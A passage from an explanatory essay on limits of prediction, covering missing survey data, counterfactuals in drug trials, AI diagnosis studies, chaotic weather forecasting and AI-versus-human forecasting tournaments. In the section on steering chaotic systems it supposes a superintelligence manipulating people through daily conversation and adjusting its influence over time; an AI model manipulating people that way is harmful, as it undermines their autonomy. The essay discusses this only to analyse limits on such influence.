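where m is the share of yeses among the households that stayed silent. Officials have heard nothing from them, so m could be anything from 0 to 1. If it is 0, the true share is 33 per cent. If it is 1, the true share is 73 per cent.

The range is 40 points wide because 40 per cent of households did not reply. Its width does not depend on the replies received, since moving m from 0 to 1 always adds the whole silent group. A larger survey reduces only the chance error. With 600 replies, the usual margin of error around the 55 per cent is about 4 points. With 60,000 it would fall to 0.4 points, but if 40 per cent of households still did not reply, the range would still run from 33 to 73 per cent.

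To narrow the range without new evidence, officials have to assume something about the silent households.

| Assumed share of yeses among silent households | Share of all households that would say yes |
|---|---|
| Anything at all | 33% to 73% |
| Within 15 points of those who replied | 49% to 61% |
| Within 10 points of those who replied | 51% to 59% |
| The same as those who replied | 55% |

If the evacuation plan works only when a majority would leave, the third row supports the plan and the second leaves it in doubt. The replies can't show which row is right. Stronger assumptions give sharper conclusions, but those conclusions deserve less trust. Dominitz and Manski call this trade-off the "Law of Decreasing Credibility".

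Researchers usually choose the last row, often after adjusting for traits such as age, and call this assumption *missing at random*. It is doubtful here, because people who ignore a letter from the government may well ignore an order from it. Economists studying wages faced the same problem in the 1970s. A person who turns down work because the pay is too low has no recorded wage, so recorded wages are not typical of what everyone could earn.

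Important surveys can have large gaps. Dominitz and Manski note that the response rate for the US government's main household survey on employment fell from close to 90 per cent to 67.1 per cent in the decade to July 2025. For a yes-or-no question, that widens the range of possible results from about 10 percentage points to 33. Their extreme case is a May 2024 election poll to which fewer than 1.4 per cent of the people approached responded. Of those who did, 54.4 per cent supported Donald Trump. Without assumptions about the rest, his support in the whole population could have been anywhere from 0.7 to 99.4 per cent.

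Nobody was that uncertain, and rightly so, since polls usually miss election results by a few points, not forty. But we know this from a different kind of data, the election results themselves, which include the votes of people who never answer pollsters. Dominitz and Manski suggest that pollsters combine election results with follow-up studies of people who didn't respond. They add that past polling errors are a good guide only if the next election resembles earlier ones.

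### The treatment a patient did not get

Even when every patient answers every question, medical data don't show how each patient would have done on a treatment they didn't get. Researchers call these unseen results *counterfactual outcomes*. Suppose 60 per cent of patients with an illness get drug A and 55 per cent of those recover, while the other 40 per cent get drug B and 45 per cent of those recover. Drug A's recovery rate may be higher only because doctors gave it to the milder cases. To compare the drugs fairly, we would need to know how the patients on B would have done on A, and the other way round.

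The arithmetic is the same as for the survey. Between 33 and 73 per cent of patients would have recovered if everyone had taken A, and between 18 and 78 per cent if everyone had taken B. The advantage of A is therefore between −45 and +55 percentage points. With two treatments this range is always 100 points wide, because each patient is missing one of the two results. It also always includes zero, so without further assumptions we could not tell which drug is better even from a billion such records.

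A randomised trial solves much of the problem by assigning drugs by lottery. The two groups then differ only by luck, so the unseen results are missing at random, and a large trial reveals both averages. But trials are rarely perfect. If 10 per cent of each group drop out, and the rest recover at rates of 55 per cent on A and 45 per cent on the other drug, A's advantage could be anywhere from −1 to +19 percentage points instead of exactly 10, depending on how many dropouts in each group recovered.

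Even a perfect trial does not measure how many more patients would recover if each were given the right drug for them. Suppose 55 per cent of patients recover on A and 45 per cent on B, with no dropouts. The trial would produce these figures if everyone who would recover on B would also recover on A, and a further 10 per cent would recover only on A. Giving everyone A would then be the best anyone could do. The trial would produce the same figures if 55 per cent of patients responded only to A and the other 45 per cent only to B. A doctor who could match each patient to the right drug would then cure them all. Better matching could therefore raise the recovery rate by anywhere from 0 to 45 percentage points, and a bigger trial of the same design would not narrow that range.

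### Whether a better reasoner could escape the limit

Dominitz and Manski (September 2025, revised May 2026) see no sign that systems built on current machine learning will outperform people at handling missing data. They present this as a cautionary case for the pursuit of superintelligence in general. Their main evidence is that the methods machine-learning researchers publish delete incomplete records, give more weight to some of the complete ones, or fill the gaps with artificial values, nearly always assuming that data are missing at random. They found no published work in the field that uses weaker assumptions and reports a range.

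In one method, a program fills in missing values and a second program tries to spot the invented ones. If the second program fails, the invented values are realistic, but they may still be wrong. For example, the first program could fill in the part of a scan hidden by a metal implant with convincing healthy tissue when the real tissue is diseased.

Dominitz and Manski also worry that machine learning's ability to handle thousands of variables will give people false confidence. The statistician Donald Rubin argued in 1977 that the missing-at-random assumption becomes more believable as researchers account for more background facts. Dominitz and Manski reply that this holds in some settings but not in general, and a crude example shows how it can fail. Suppose the households that replied to a survey are a random sample, so the 55 per cent who said yes is the right figure for the whole region.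 Officials then visit every household that said no or did not reply, and an analyst adds "visited" as a background fact. The only visited households with an answer on file are those that said no. If the analyst assumes that the other visited households would also have said no, the estimate falls from 55 per cent to 33. A careful analyst would catch this mistake, but it is harder to catch among ten thousand variables.

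This is a good argument against trusting a conclusion just because it comes from a lot of data, but it is much weaker as a forecast about AI. The way engineers fill gaps in a training set does not determine how the trained system will reason about a survey. A language model that has learned the econometrics from its training text can work out the range, question the usual assumption and propose a follow-up. Dominitz and Manski report no experiment in which people and AI systems face the same missing-data problem. They also accuse much of the profession of "incredible certitude", meaning firm conclusions that rest on assumptions nobody has reason to believe. A system that merely reported honest ranges would improve on that. They acknowledge that unpublished research may be further along, and that a different form of AI might one day find an approach no human would think of.

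A better reasoner can also look beyond the data it was given. As Dominitz and Manski say, information about the missing group can come from a different type of data or from assumptions. Skill helps with both. In the evacuation survey, officials could learn more by visiting 100 randomly chosen households that didn't reply than by sending 100,000 more letters. If 80 answer and 40 per cent of those say yes, the missing share falls from 40 to 8 per cent, and the range narrows to between 46 and 54 per cent, apart from the chance error in so small a sample.

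For the two drugs, a researcher might suspect that a certain gene determines who responds to which, and run a trial that reports the results for each version of the gene. If everyone with one version recovers on A and no one with it recovers on B, little uncertainty remains about which drug those patients respond to. Or laboratory work might show that both drugs attack the microbe in the same way, but A does it more strongly. It would then be reasonable to assume that hardly anyone responds to B but not to A, so matching patients to drugs more accurately would help little. A superintelligence would be better at thinking of the gene or the mechanism.

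Part of the limit remains however able the reasoner is. Anyone who has only the survey replies and makes no assumptions can correctly answer only "33 to 73 per cent". Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either. The assumption that replies are missing at random is about as simple as an assumption can be, but Dominitz and Manski know of no serious reason to think simpler hypotheses more likely to be true. Many scientists trust simplicity more than Dominitz and Manski do, but officials can hardly use it to work out whether people who ignored a letter would also ignore an order.

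No one can watch the same patient both take A and not take A at the same moment. Every claim about what would have happened to a particular person therefore assumes that someone else, or the same person at another time, is similar enough to compare. Researchers can make that similarity very close when they can run many experiments, but not otherwise. For example, Dominitz and Manski point out that there is only one climate history to learn from, and that several models fit it reasonably well.

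How much this harms decisions depends on whether the range includes the threshold for acting. If the government should go ahead whenever more than 30 per cent of households would leave, the threshold is outside the range and the original survey is good enough. If the threshold is inside the range, officials must gather other evidence, defend an assumption, or use a rule that doesn't need probabilities, such as minimax regret.

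### Diagnosis by questions and tests

Good diagnosticians choose what evidence to gather as well as interpret it. Microsoft tested both skills together in a study published in *Science* on October 22, 2026, and announced in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The study compared an AI system called MAI-DxO with physicians on simulated cases. Earlier tests of medical AI mostly supplied all the facts at once, but "no patient ever came to see me with a nice summary," said Dominic King of Microsoft AI in KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026).

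*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the research, describes the design. It uses 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The doctor or AI system first sees two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions, orders tests, and commits to one diagnosis when ready. A language model called the gatekeeper has the full case file and reveals a finding only when asked for it. Another model compares the diagnosis with the published one and counts it as correct if it would lead to largely the same treatment. The researchers also added up the price of the tests.

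MAI-DxO makes a single language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the most likely diseases, and another picks the tests that best distinguish between them. A third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to expensive tests that would add little, and the last checks the panel's work for errors.

In the 2026 study, MAI-DxO diagnosed 83 per cent of the very hard cases correctly, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians got 36 per cent right with textbooks and online references, and 22 per cent without. On a set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and physicians scored 47 per cent.

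These results set a minimum for the best accuracy achievable. The system had only information that a physician could have obtained by asking, so that information was enough for at least 83 per cent accuracy on the hard cases and 80 per cent on the emergency ones. The physicians could therefore have improved by at least 47 points and 33 points. Using reference works raised their accuracy on the hard cases by 14 points, less than a quarter of the gap between their unaided score and the system's. Most of the shortfall must have had causes that looking things up did not fix, such as not knowing which disease to look up or which question to ask.

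Results from the earlier version help to separate the effect of medical knowledge from the effect of choosing tests. Without the panel, OpenAI's o3 model diagnosed 78.6 per cent of cases correctly but ordered tests worth $7,850 per case. With the panel, it scored 81.9 per cent and spent $4,735. A version that kept to a budget scored 79.9 per cent for about $2,400, less than the $2,963 that physicians spent. The panel therefore mainly saved money for a model that already knew a lot of medicine. In one case, the patient had drunk hand sanitiser in hospital while being treated for alcohol withdrawal. Without the panel, o3 focused on a reaction to antibiotics, spent $3,431 on tests, including a brain scan, and reached the wrong diagnosis. The panel asked the patient about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests, and confirmed the correct diagnosis for $795.

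Weaker models gained more accuracy from the panel, perhaps because it made them keep a list of possible diseases. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports on a study by Arya Rao of Harvard Medical School and colleagues. They found that language models were good at naming the final diagnosis but worse at listing the possibilities, which matters because doctors can't test for a disease that nobody has considered.

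The 21 physicians in the earlier version were all generalists, who spent about 12 minutes on each case and in real life could have referred the patient to a specialist. Nori and colleagues ask whether an entire hospital team would be a fairer comparison, and the 2026 study did not include one. The correct answers came from published cases, so human doctors and laboratories had already solved every case, given enough time. The study is therefore strong evidence that a lone generalist could do much better, but it provides little evidence about how far a good hospital falls short. Better diagnosis by generalists would still matter, because lone generalists are the first doctors many patients see, and sometimes the only ones.

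### What simulated cases leave out

Journals publish puzzling cases that somebody eventually solved, so the hard set leaves out patients whose illness no one ever explains. The highest achievable accuracy is therefore probably higher on this set than in an ordinary clinic. The set also contains no healthy patients, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system finds a disease that isn't there. Such false alarms matter a great deal where serious illness is rare. If 10 people in 1,000 have a serious disease, and a system detects 8 of them but wrongly suspects 5 per cent of the rest, only about one in seven of the people it suspects will be ill.

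The simulation also lacks some data, because doctors and AI systems often ordered tests that the original hospital never ran. When the gatekeeper replied that no result was available, this revealed that the test was on the wrong track, so the researchers had it invent results consistent with the rest of the case. Physicians reviewed 508 of its responses, flagged eight as possibly inappropriate and judged that none gave away the diagnosis. But the gatekeeper had access to the diagnosis when it invented the results, so they may mislead less often than real ones.

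The physicians also received everything as text. That handicaps people who are used to noticing how a patient looks and moves, and it spares the AI system from having to notice these things. The same reservation applies to another *Science* study from spring 2026, which used real emergency department cases. Epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o1 model outperformed physicians in that study on a range of diagnostic tasks. The researchers stressed that clinicians must also attend to images, sounds and nonverbal cues, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). Because the two studies agree, the models' lead is unlikely to be a quirk of Microsoft's simulation. Neither study shows that patients would recover more often, since a correct diagnosis helps only if it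 leads to better treatment.

Microsoft next plans to test MAI-DxO on patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where researchers will compare its assessments with those physicians make independently. KSL reports that the test will take place in emergency waiting rooms. Many people there have nothing seriously wrong with them, so the researchers should at last be able to count false alarms. Missed illnesses will be harder to count, because a patient will probably go home without further tests if the system and the physician both think the patient is fine. Unless someone follows up with these patients, the data won't include the mistakes that the system and the physician both made.

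## Risk appraisal: how far ahead chaotic systems can be predicted

A correct diagnosis describes the present, but to decide about an evacuation, the mayor also needs to know where the storm will be in three days. Even an excellent picture of today's weather may not be enough to predict that, because the atmosphere is *chaotic*, meaning that small errors in a description of it grow exponentially. Eventually the forecast is no closer to the real weather than a randomly chosen day from the same season would be.

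### The prediction horizon

If the error starts at δ₀, then after time t it has grown to about

δ(t) ≈ δ₀ × e^(λt)

The growth rate λ is called the Lyapunov exponent, and a positive value is the usual mark of chaos. Suppose a forecast becomes useless once its error reaches Δ. Solving for the time at which that happens gives the *prediction horizon*:

T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ / δ₀)

Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every 1.5 days, and the forecast becomes useless once the error has grown a thousandfold. Ten doublings multiply the error by 1,024, so the forecast is useful for about 15 days. If meteorologists could measure the starting state a thousand times more accurately, the error would have to grow a millionfold before the forecast became useless. That would take only ten more doublings, or 15 more days.

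| Starting measurements | Growth that ruins the forecast | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 1,000 times | 15 days |
| 10 times better | 10,000 times | 20 days |
| 1,000 times better | 1 million times | 30 days |
| 1 million times better | 1 billion times | 45 days |

The rate at which errors grow is a property of the atmosphere, so better reasoning cannot lower it. Better reasoning can only reduce the starting error or the errors that a faulty forecasting model adds. Greater accuracy brings steeply diminishing returns, but the formula sets no upper limit on how far ahead a forecast can reach.

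If measurement error cannot fall below some minimum, there is a limit to how far ahead a chaotic system can be predicted. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) gives a toy example in which an object's position each second, in metres, is the square of its previous position, minus 1.9. Someone who measures the starting position to within about the width of an atom can predict the object's movements for 49 seconds. Measuring a million times more precisely extends this to 74 seconds. Even with an error as small as the Planck length, which the paper takes to be the smallest measurable distance, the movements can be predicted for only about three times the original 49 seconds.

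### Lorenz's stronger claim

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that the atmosphere may be even harder to predict than the formula implies. The formula assumes that errors grow at a single rate, but errors about smaller features of the weather grow faster. An error about an eddy soon spoils the forecast of the cloud around it, and later the forecast of the thousand-kilometre-wide cyclone that contains the cloud.

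Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, illustrates the argument with a weather model that divides the air into boxes and ignores all variation inside each box. Suppose the observations are perfect and the forecasts are good for seven days. Halving the width of the boxes confines the error to smaller scales, but if errors there grow twice as fast, the improvement adds only three and a half days. The next halving adds half as much again. Even after infinitely many halvings, the horizon would be

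7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days

The sum stays finite as long as each halving adds a fixed fraction, not necessarily half, of what the previous one added. *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (Valadão, Aurell and colleagues, 2026) re-examines Lorenz's claim using the standard theory of turbulence, in which the fraction is about 0.63 and the terms add up to 2.7 times the first one.

Brisch and Kantz (2019), in *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems*, put the condition more generally: the horizon is strictly finite if the growth rate rises fast enough as errors shrink. In turbulence, the growth rate is inversely proportional to the square of the error. The calculation by Valadão and colleagues then amounts to

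T ≈ T_max × (1 − (δ₀ / Δ)²)

where T_max is the horizon for a vanishingly small starting error. A forecaster whose starting error is half the tolerable size already has 75 per cent of the longest possible horizon. At a tenth of the tolerable size, the figure is 99 per cent, and perfect measurement would add only the last 1 per cent.

Real air has a smallest eddy size because viscosity smooths out anything smaller. Below that size errors grow at a single rate again, so in principle a forecaster could still extend the horizon by measuring more precisely, but in practice the errors grow far too fast. For a wind of 10 metres per second and eddies a kilometre across, the formulas in Valadão and colleagues imply that gaining another 100 seconds would require dividing the starting error by a number with more than ten thousand digits. The random motion of air molecules would keep measurements from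 getting anywhere near that precise.

Nobody has proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, have the property Lorenz proposed. Palmer linked the question to the then-unsolved problem of whether the equations always have smooth solutions. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that mathematicians at OpenAI directing 10,000 AI agents solved that problem in September 2026, by proving that solutions can break down, or "blow up". But the proof does not show how fast errors spread in ordinary weather, so the case for Lorenz's claim still rests on the theory of turbulence and on simulations.

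### How far ahead forecasters can see

Heninger and Johnson put the present limit at about 10 days, after which simulations of the atmosphere do worse than a guess from historical averages. Estimates of the ultimate limit are higher. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the familiar figure of two weeks to a 1966 report on an early computer model in which errors doubled every five days. One later study they summarise found that cutting today's errors in starting conditions to a tenth would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. Detailed simulations put the limit at about 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 within them. Averages over many forecasts may keep some skill for 23 days.

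Vonich and Hakim think the limit may be even further away. They ran GraphCast, an AI weather model, from 732 starting times in 2020, then gradually adjusted the starting states until the forecasts matched the weather that followed. This cut the average error at ten days by 86 per cent. They matched a subset of 61 forecasts to 32 days of weather, and these stayed useful for 27.5 days.

Nobody could have issued these forecasts at the time, because finding the right starting states required knowing the weather that followed. Vonich and Hakim present the result as proof that such states exist. Even in a chaotic system, a perfect model run from the true state would never go wrong, so their existence alone would not be surprising. But this version of GraphCast works on a grid of about 110 kilometres, which is too coarse to represent clouds or eddies, and it still followed the real atmosphere for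 almost a month. Vonich and Hakim argue that no starting state should have made this possible if small-scale errors ruined every forecast within two weeks.

The argument has a gap, because someone who knows the outcome can choose adjustments that happen to imitate the later effects of the eddies. The forecasts that Vonich and Hakim matched to only 14 days of weather lost their advantage around day 30. That is 16 days after the matched period ended, a gap close to the conventional limit. AI models also seem to lack the mechanism in dispute. Palmer describes an experiment in which Tobias Selz and George Craig cut the starting errors to a thousandth of their usual size. The smallest-scale errors then grew rapidly in physics-based models, as Lorenz's argument implies, but not in the AI model Pangu-Weather.

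Some of the adjustments also made up for faults in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same adjusted starting states to Pangu-Weather, its average error fell by at most 21 per cent, on day four, when GraphCast's fell by 62 per cent. In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), they adjusted GraphCast instead of the starting states, which improved its forecasts about as much. They then adjusted both, but kept a change to the starting state only if it also helped Pangu-Weather. The gap between the two models' improvements shrank from 64 per cent to 10 per cent. Starting states that help both models are probably closer to the true weather, but they still had to be found with hindsight.

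By conventional estimates, useful daily forecasts could therefore extend perhaps five to ten days further ahead than they do now. The hindsight experiments suggest that a larger gain is possible but do not establish it, and even that gain would not let forecasters tell the mayor the date of next season's storm.

### Hurricanes

Evacuations depend on forecasts for the next few days, which are well inside the prediction horizon. These forecasts can still become more accurate, and AI has recently improved them. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (August 2026) reports that, in the company's tests on storms from 2023 and 2024, its WeatherNext model forecast a storm's path, strength and wind pattern three days ahead as well as earlier models did two days ahead. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that WeatherNext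 also predicted storm tracks better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts in the 2026 season up to early September.

At the pace of the past 20 years, forecasters would have needed about a decade to gain that extra day. Heninger and Johnson guess that weather forecasts have improved at a steady rate because computing power grew exponentially while each further gain became exponentially harder. WeatherNext gained its day using data on a 28-kilometre grid, which Google DeepMind describes as 100 times coarser than what traditional models need. The company says nobody fully understands why that is enough. Earlier forecasters had evidently not used all the information in their data, so part of the apparent limit on prediction came from their methods rather than from the atmosphere.

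Storm forecasts can probably still improve. WeatherNext's three-day forecasts misplace a storm by around 100 kilometres on average, which can make them wrong about whether a particular town will be hit. A two-week limit on forecasting large weather systems does not explain an error of that size after three days. Better starting data may reduce the error. *WeatherNext 3*, a newer Google DeepMind model, takes in the latest satellite data every hour, whereas earlier AI models started only from a processed picture of the atmosphere and inherited its biases.

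### From chaos to limits on superintelligence

Heninger and Johnson extend the argument from weather to intelligence in general. Every forecast starts with some error because instruments have finite precision, theories are approximate and outside forces affect the system. Better science can reduce these errors, but uncertainty at the scale of atoms will remain because it follows from quantum mechanics. Chaos can amplify this uncertainty to a visible size surprisingly quickly.

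In pinball, the uncertainty in the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits one of the round disks on the table, so after 12 bounces an error the size of an atom is as large as a disk (Heninger, 2023). Measuring the position a thousand times more finely, if that were possible, would let someone predict about four more bounces. The same would be true for a superintelligence, which is why Heninger and Johnson expect diminishing returns to intelligence in chaotic systems.

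*Limits of the Technological Singularity* draws a stronger conclusion, that superintelligent machines may be only marginally better than people at predicting and planning. This follows only if how far ahead they can predict is a good measure of success. But in a competition, a small advantage in foresight can matter a great deal. The paper itself gives the example of a machine that can dominate trading because it can predict the stock market five seconds further ahead than its rivals.

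Applying this argument to the human brain is more speculative. Single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically, but Heninger and Johnson acknowledge that they can also behave quite regularly, and that nobody knows whether the whole brain amplifies atomic uncertainty into differences in behaviour. They think chaos probably makes some important aspects of behaviour unpredictable. If so, a superintelligence might find people harder to manipulate, because it could not always foresee how they would respond to what it said or showed them. Controlling them precisely over a long period would be especially difficult.

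This is much less certain than the physics. Unpredictable parts can form a predictable whole. Colliding molecules produce a steady air pressure, and people with noisy neurons still reliably stop at red lights. Manipulators also seldom need to predict individuals. A fraudster who writes to a million people only has to know that about one in a thousand will pay.

### Forecasting the odds

The fraudster relies on statistics, which can stay predictable long after the details are not. Nobody can predict where the object in the toy equation will be after five minutes, but it will be between −2 and 2 metres, and a long record would show how often it visits each part of that range. Similarly, the mayor cannot know whether a storm will hit in a particular week ten years from now, but she can decide whether a barrier is worth building if she knows that the chance of a storm is 0.2 per season.

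Heninger and Johnson accept this for relatively simple chaotic systems and expect that a superintelligence could predict such statistics better than people do. They add that in other systems the statistics themselves shift unpredictably, or depend on how the system started. In those systems, a long record is a poor guide. If storms become more common in a way nobody can foresee, the mayor can't rely on the 0.2 either.

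Forecasters can also estimate how uncertain a particular forecast is. Palmer explains that they usually run about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states and trust the result more when the forecasts stay close together. Google DeepMind now runs 1,000 for each cyclone, which helps with rare outcomes such as sudden strengthening. If an outcome has a 1 in 200 chance, a set of 50 forecasts will most likely miss it, while a set of 1,000 will contain about five examples.

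Forecast probabilities have already changed when relief agencies act. Agencies used to send food and medicine only after a disaster, because single forecasts were too unreliable to act on. Palmer reports that they now choose a threshold by weighing costs against benefits, and send supplies in advance when the forecast probability exceeds it. The mayor's 10 per cent tipping point is the same kind of threshold.

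### Steering without long-range prediction

Some good plans, like the mayor's barrier, hardly depend on forecasts. Heninger observes that pinball players often improve by avoiding the chaotic parts of the game. One reader of *You can't predict a game of pinball* objects that Heninger calculated what happens to a ball when nobody is playing, which doesn't show how skilled a player can become. The objection is sound, because a player can use the flippers again after bounces that nobody could predict. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* argues more broadly that chaos would limit a superintelligence but not prevent it from outsmarting humanity.

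Repeated small corrections can make a chaotic system behave predictably, as the physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed in 1990. In the toy equation, an object at exactly −0.9663 metres would stay there, because squaring that number and subtracting 1.9 gives −0.9663 again. The balance is unstable because a small deviation nearly doubles every second.

A controller who can measure the position only to within a millimetre can still keep the object near the balance point indefinitely. She waits until the object happens to pass close to that point, then pushes it back every second by whatever deviation she measures. Each push leaves the object at most 1 millimetre off, and a second later it is at most about 2 millimetres off. Allowing for the measurement error, no push needs to be larger than about 3 millimetres. Without the pushes, an error of a millimetre would grow to the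 size of the whole range in roughly ten seconds. Even measurements a million times finer than an atom would allow prediction only 74 seconds ahead.

She needs very little information. Control theorists have proved that the minimum, in bits per step, is the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which deviations grow each step, which here comes to just under one bit per second. But the information has to arrive before the deviation becomes too large to correct, and she needs a way to push. Meteorologists can track a hurricane every hour, far faster than errors about its path grow, but they have no way to push it. In principle, a tiny disturbance now could divert a storm two weeks later, but to choose the right disturbance they would have to predict its effects over those two weeks, and chaos prevents that.

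The same conditions apply to manipulating people. A system that talks to someone every day can observe each response and adjust what it says next, so unpredictability months ahead would give that person little protection. Breaking off contact would help more. If the brain is as chaotic as Heninger and Johnson suspect, the person's behaviour would then drift away from what the system had planned, and friends who kept talking to the person could correct the system's influence in the meantime.

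## Risk appraisal: forecasting human affairs

The mayor's evacuation plan depends on people as well as on the storm. The next town has promised to take in evacuees, but voters may replace its council before storm season, and the new members may not keep the promise. Meteorologists can use equations to calculate how fast a forecasting error grows. Nobody has such equations for councils and elections, so researchers mostly study the limits of political forecasting by collecting forecasts and scoring their accuracy.

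### The Brier score

The usual score for forecasts of yes-or-no events is the *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. Someone who says 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who says 50 per cent scores 0.25 either way.

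Suppose the best available evidence supports a 30 per cent chance that the next town will break its promise.

| Forecast | Score if the town breaks its promise | Score if it keeps it | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.70 |

Even a perfect forecaster can expect no less than 0.21, the score for saying exactly 30 per cent. In general, if the evidence supports a probability q and the forecaster says p,

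expected score = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term is the lowest expected score the evidence allows, so it limits how well anyone can forecast. It is 0.25 when the evidence supports even odds and 0 when the evidence settles the matter. The second term is the penalty for misjudging the evidence. A misjudgement of ten percentage points adds only 0.01 to the expected score, a difference that luck can easily hide. Someone who said 40 per cent each time would have to answer about 340 independent questions like this one before their expected shortfall was twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out chance.

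### Calibration and discrimination

A good average score takes two skills. *Calibration* is the match between forecasts and frequencies: of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster calls 30 per cent likely, about 30 per cent happen. *Discrimination* is the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the average Brier score combines the two:

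average Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + calibration error

Uncertainty here is the score of someone who always forecasts the event's overall frequency. The mayor's storms come in a fifth of seasons, so their uncertainty is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The table compares three people who forecast those storms, two of them using the 90 per cent alarm.

| Forecaster | Discrimination | Calibration error | Brier score |
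|---|---|---|---|
| Says 20% every season | 0 | 0 | 0.160 |
| Says 69% when the alarm sounds and 3% when it doesn't | 0.085 | 0 | 0.075 |
| Says 100% when the alarm sounds and 0% when it doesn't | 0.085 | 0.025 | 0.100 |

The first forecaster is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding when to evacuate. The third is overconfident, but a colleague who has kept records can easily correct for that by reading every "100 per cent" as 69 per cent, without knowing anything about storms. Better discrimination takes more evidence or a better understanding of it.

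### Why the floor is rarely known

An election happens once, so nobody can rerun it to see whether a candidate wins 30 per cent of the time. A forecaster whose score averages 0.10 over many elections may have forecast hard questions as well as possible or easy ones badly. As with the Bayes error in diagnosis, it is much easier to show that the lowest achievable error is small than that it is large.

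New evidence also moves the floor. Suppose a reporter asks the candidates for the next town council whether they would honour the promise. Their answers are equally likely to lower the risk of a broken promise to 5 per cent or raise it to 55. The average is still 30 per cent, but the expected score of a perfect forecaster falls from 0.21 to about 0.15. News lowers the floor on average, though it sometimes raises it, as when a 5 per cent risk becomes an even chance. In practice, a forecaster who can read ten times as many documents before the deadline has more evidence than one who can't, even if the documents are public.

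### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

In their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They were thinking particularly of teams, and especially of people with simple automated tools. They argued that such events are so random that trained people's forecasts already have close to the lowest error possible. They also argued that the speed of machines, which is decisive in chess, does not matter in most areas of life.

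They add that they don't know how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration. Murphy's formula suggests a test: have a statistician recalibrate the human forecasts, then check whether the AI system still leads. If it does, the system is better at telling likely events from unlikely ones; otherwise, its lead came from the humans' poor calibration.

The prediction could also come true for a different reason than the one they give. AI systems might fail to outperform the best people even though the lowest achievable error is far below that of both.

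### Professionals against bots

People were much better forecasters than AI when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote. LSE's *Who is the better forecaster humans or generative AI* (2023) describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 forecast less accurately than a crowd of people, perhaps partly because it couldn't follow the news. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that as late as October 2025, the newer GPT-4.5 had an average Brier score (lower is better) of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for "superforecasters", the psychologist Philip Tetlock's name for people with exceptional forecasting records.

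The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments that come close to the test Narayanan and Kapoor described. AI programs, or bots, answer several hundred questions, and a team of ten professional forecasters answers some of the same ones. In the second quarter of 2025, 96 bots took part, and 93 questions allowed a direct comparison. The bots had two hours for each question and couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. The professionals had two days and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. Metaculus chose the ten best bots by their results on the other questions, so that luck on the shared questions could not affect the choice. It then combined each team's forecasts into a single forecast for each question.

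Metaculus uses a logarithmic score instead of the Brier score. On a yes-or-no question, the probability the bot team gave to the actual outcome is divided by the probability the professionals gave it, and the team's score is 100 times the natural logarithm of that ratio. A score of zero is a tie. The last column of the table converts the average scores into probabilities. This conversion is approximate because some questions asked for a number or had several possible answers.

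| Tournament | Bot team's average score | Probability the bots gave to actual outcomes, compared with the professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 11% lower |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 9% lower |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 16% lower |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1% lower |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% lower |

In the second quarter of 2025, every professional forecaster beat every bot. By the spring 2026 tournament, the professionals' lead had almost disappeared. That tournament had 173 bots and 297 questions, 99 of which the professionals also answered. Metaculus gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of −4.87 to 2.37 for the bot team's score, so either side may have been slightly better. The professionals did better on 64 per cent of the shared questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

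*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports an even closer finish in the next tournament. The professionals led the bot team by 0.26 points a question, a gap that chance would easily produce between equally good teams. Individual professionals still did better than individual bots, taking six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so the close result depended on picking good bots as well as combining them.

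The professionals worked as a team and could use AI tools, so these tournaments meet Narayanan and Kapoor's conditions for the human side. The questions fit the prediction less well, because they range from elections to Tesla's car deliveries. On this evidence the prediction has held so far, since the bots have matched the professionals but not beaten them. The interval for spring rules out a large lead for either side, but only on questions of this kind and with that season's bots.

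### The Metaculus Cup

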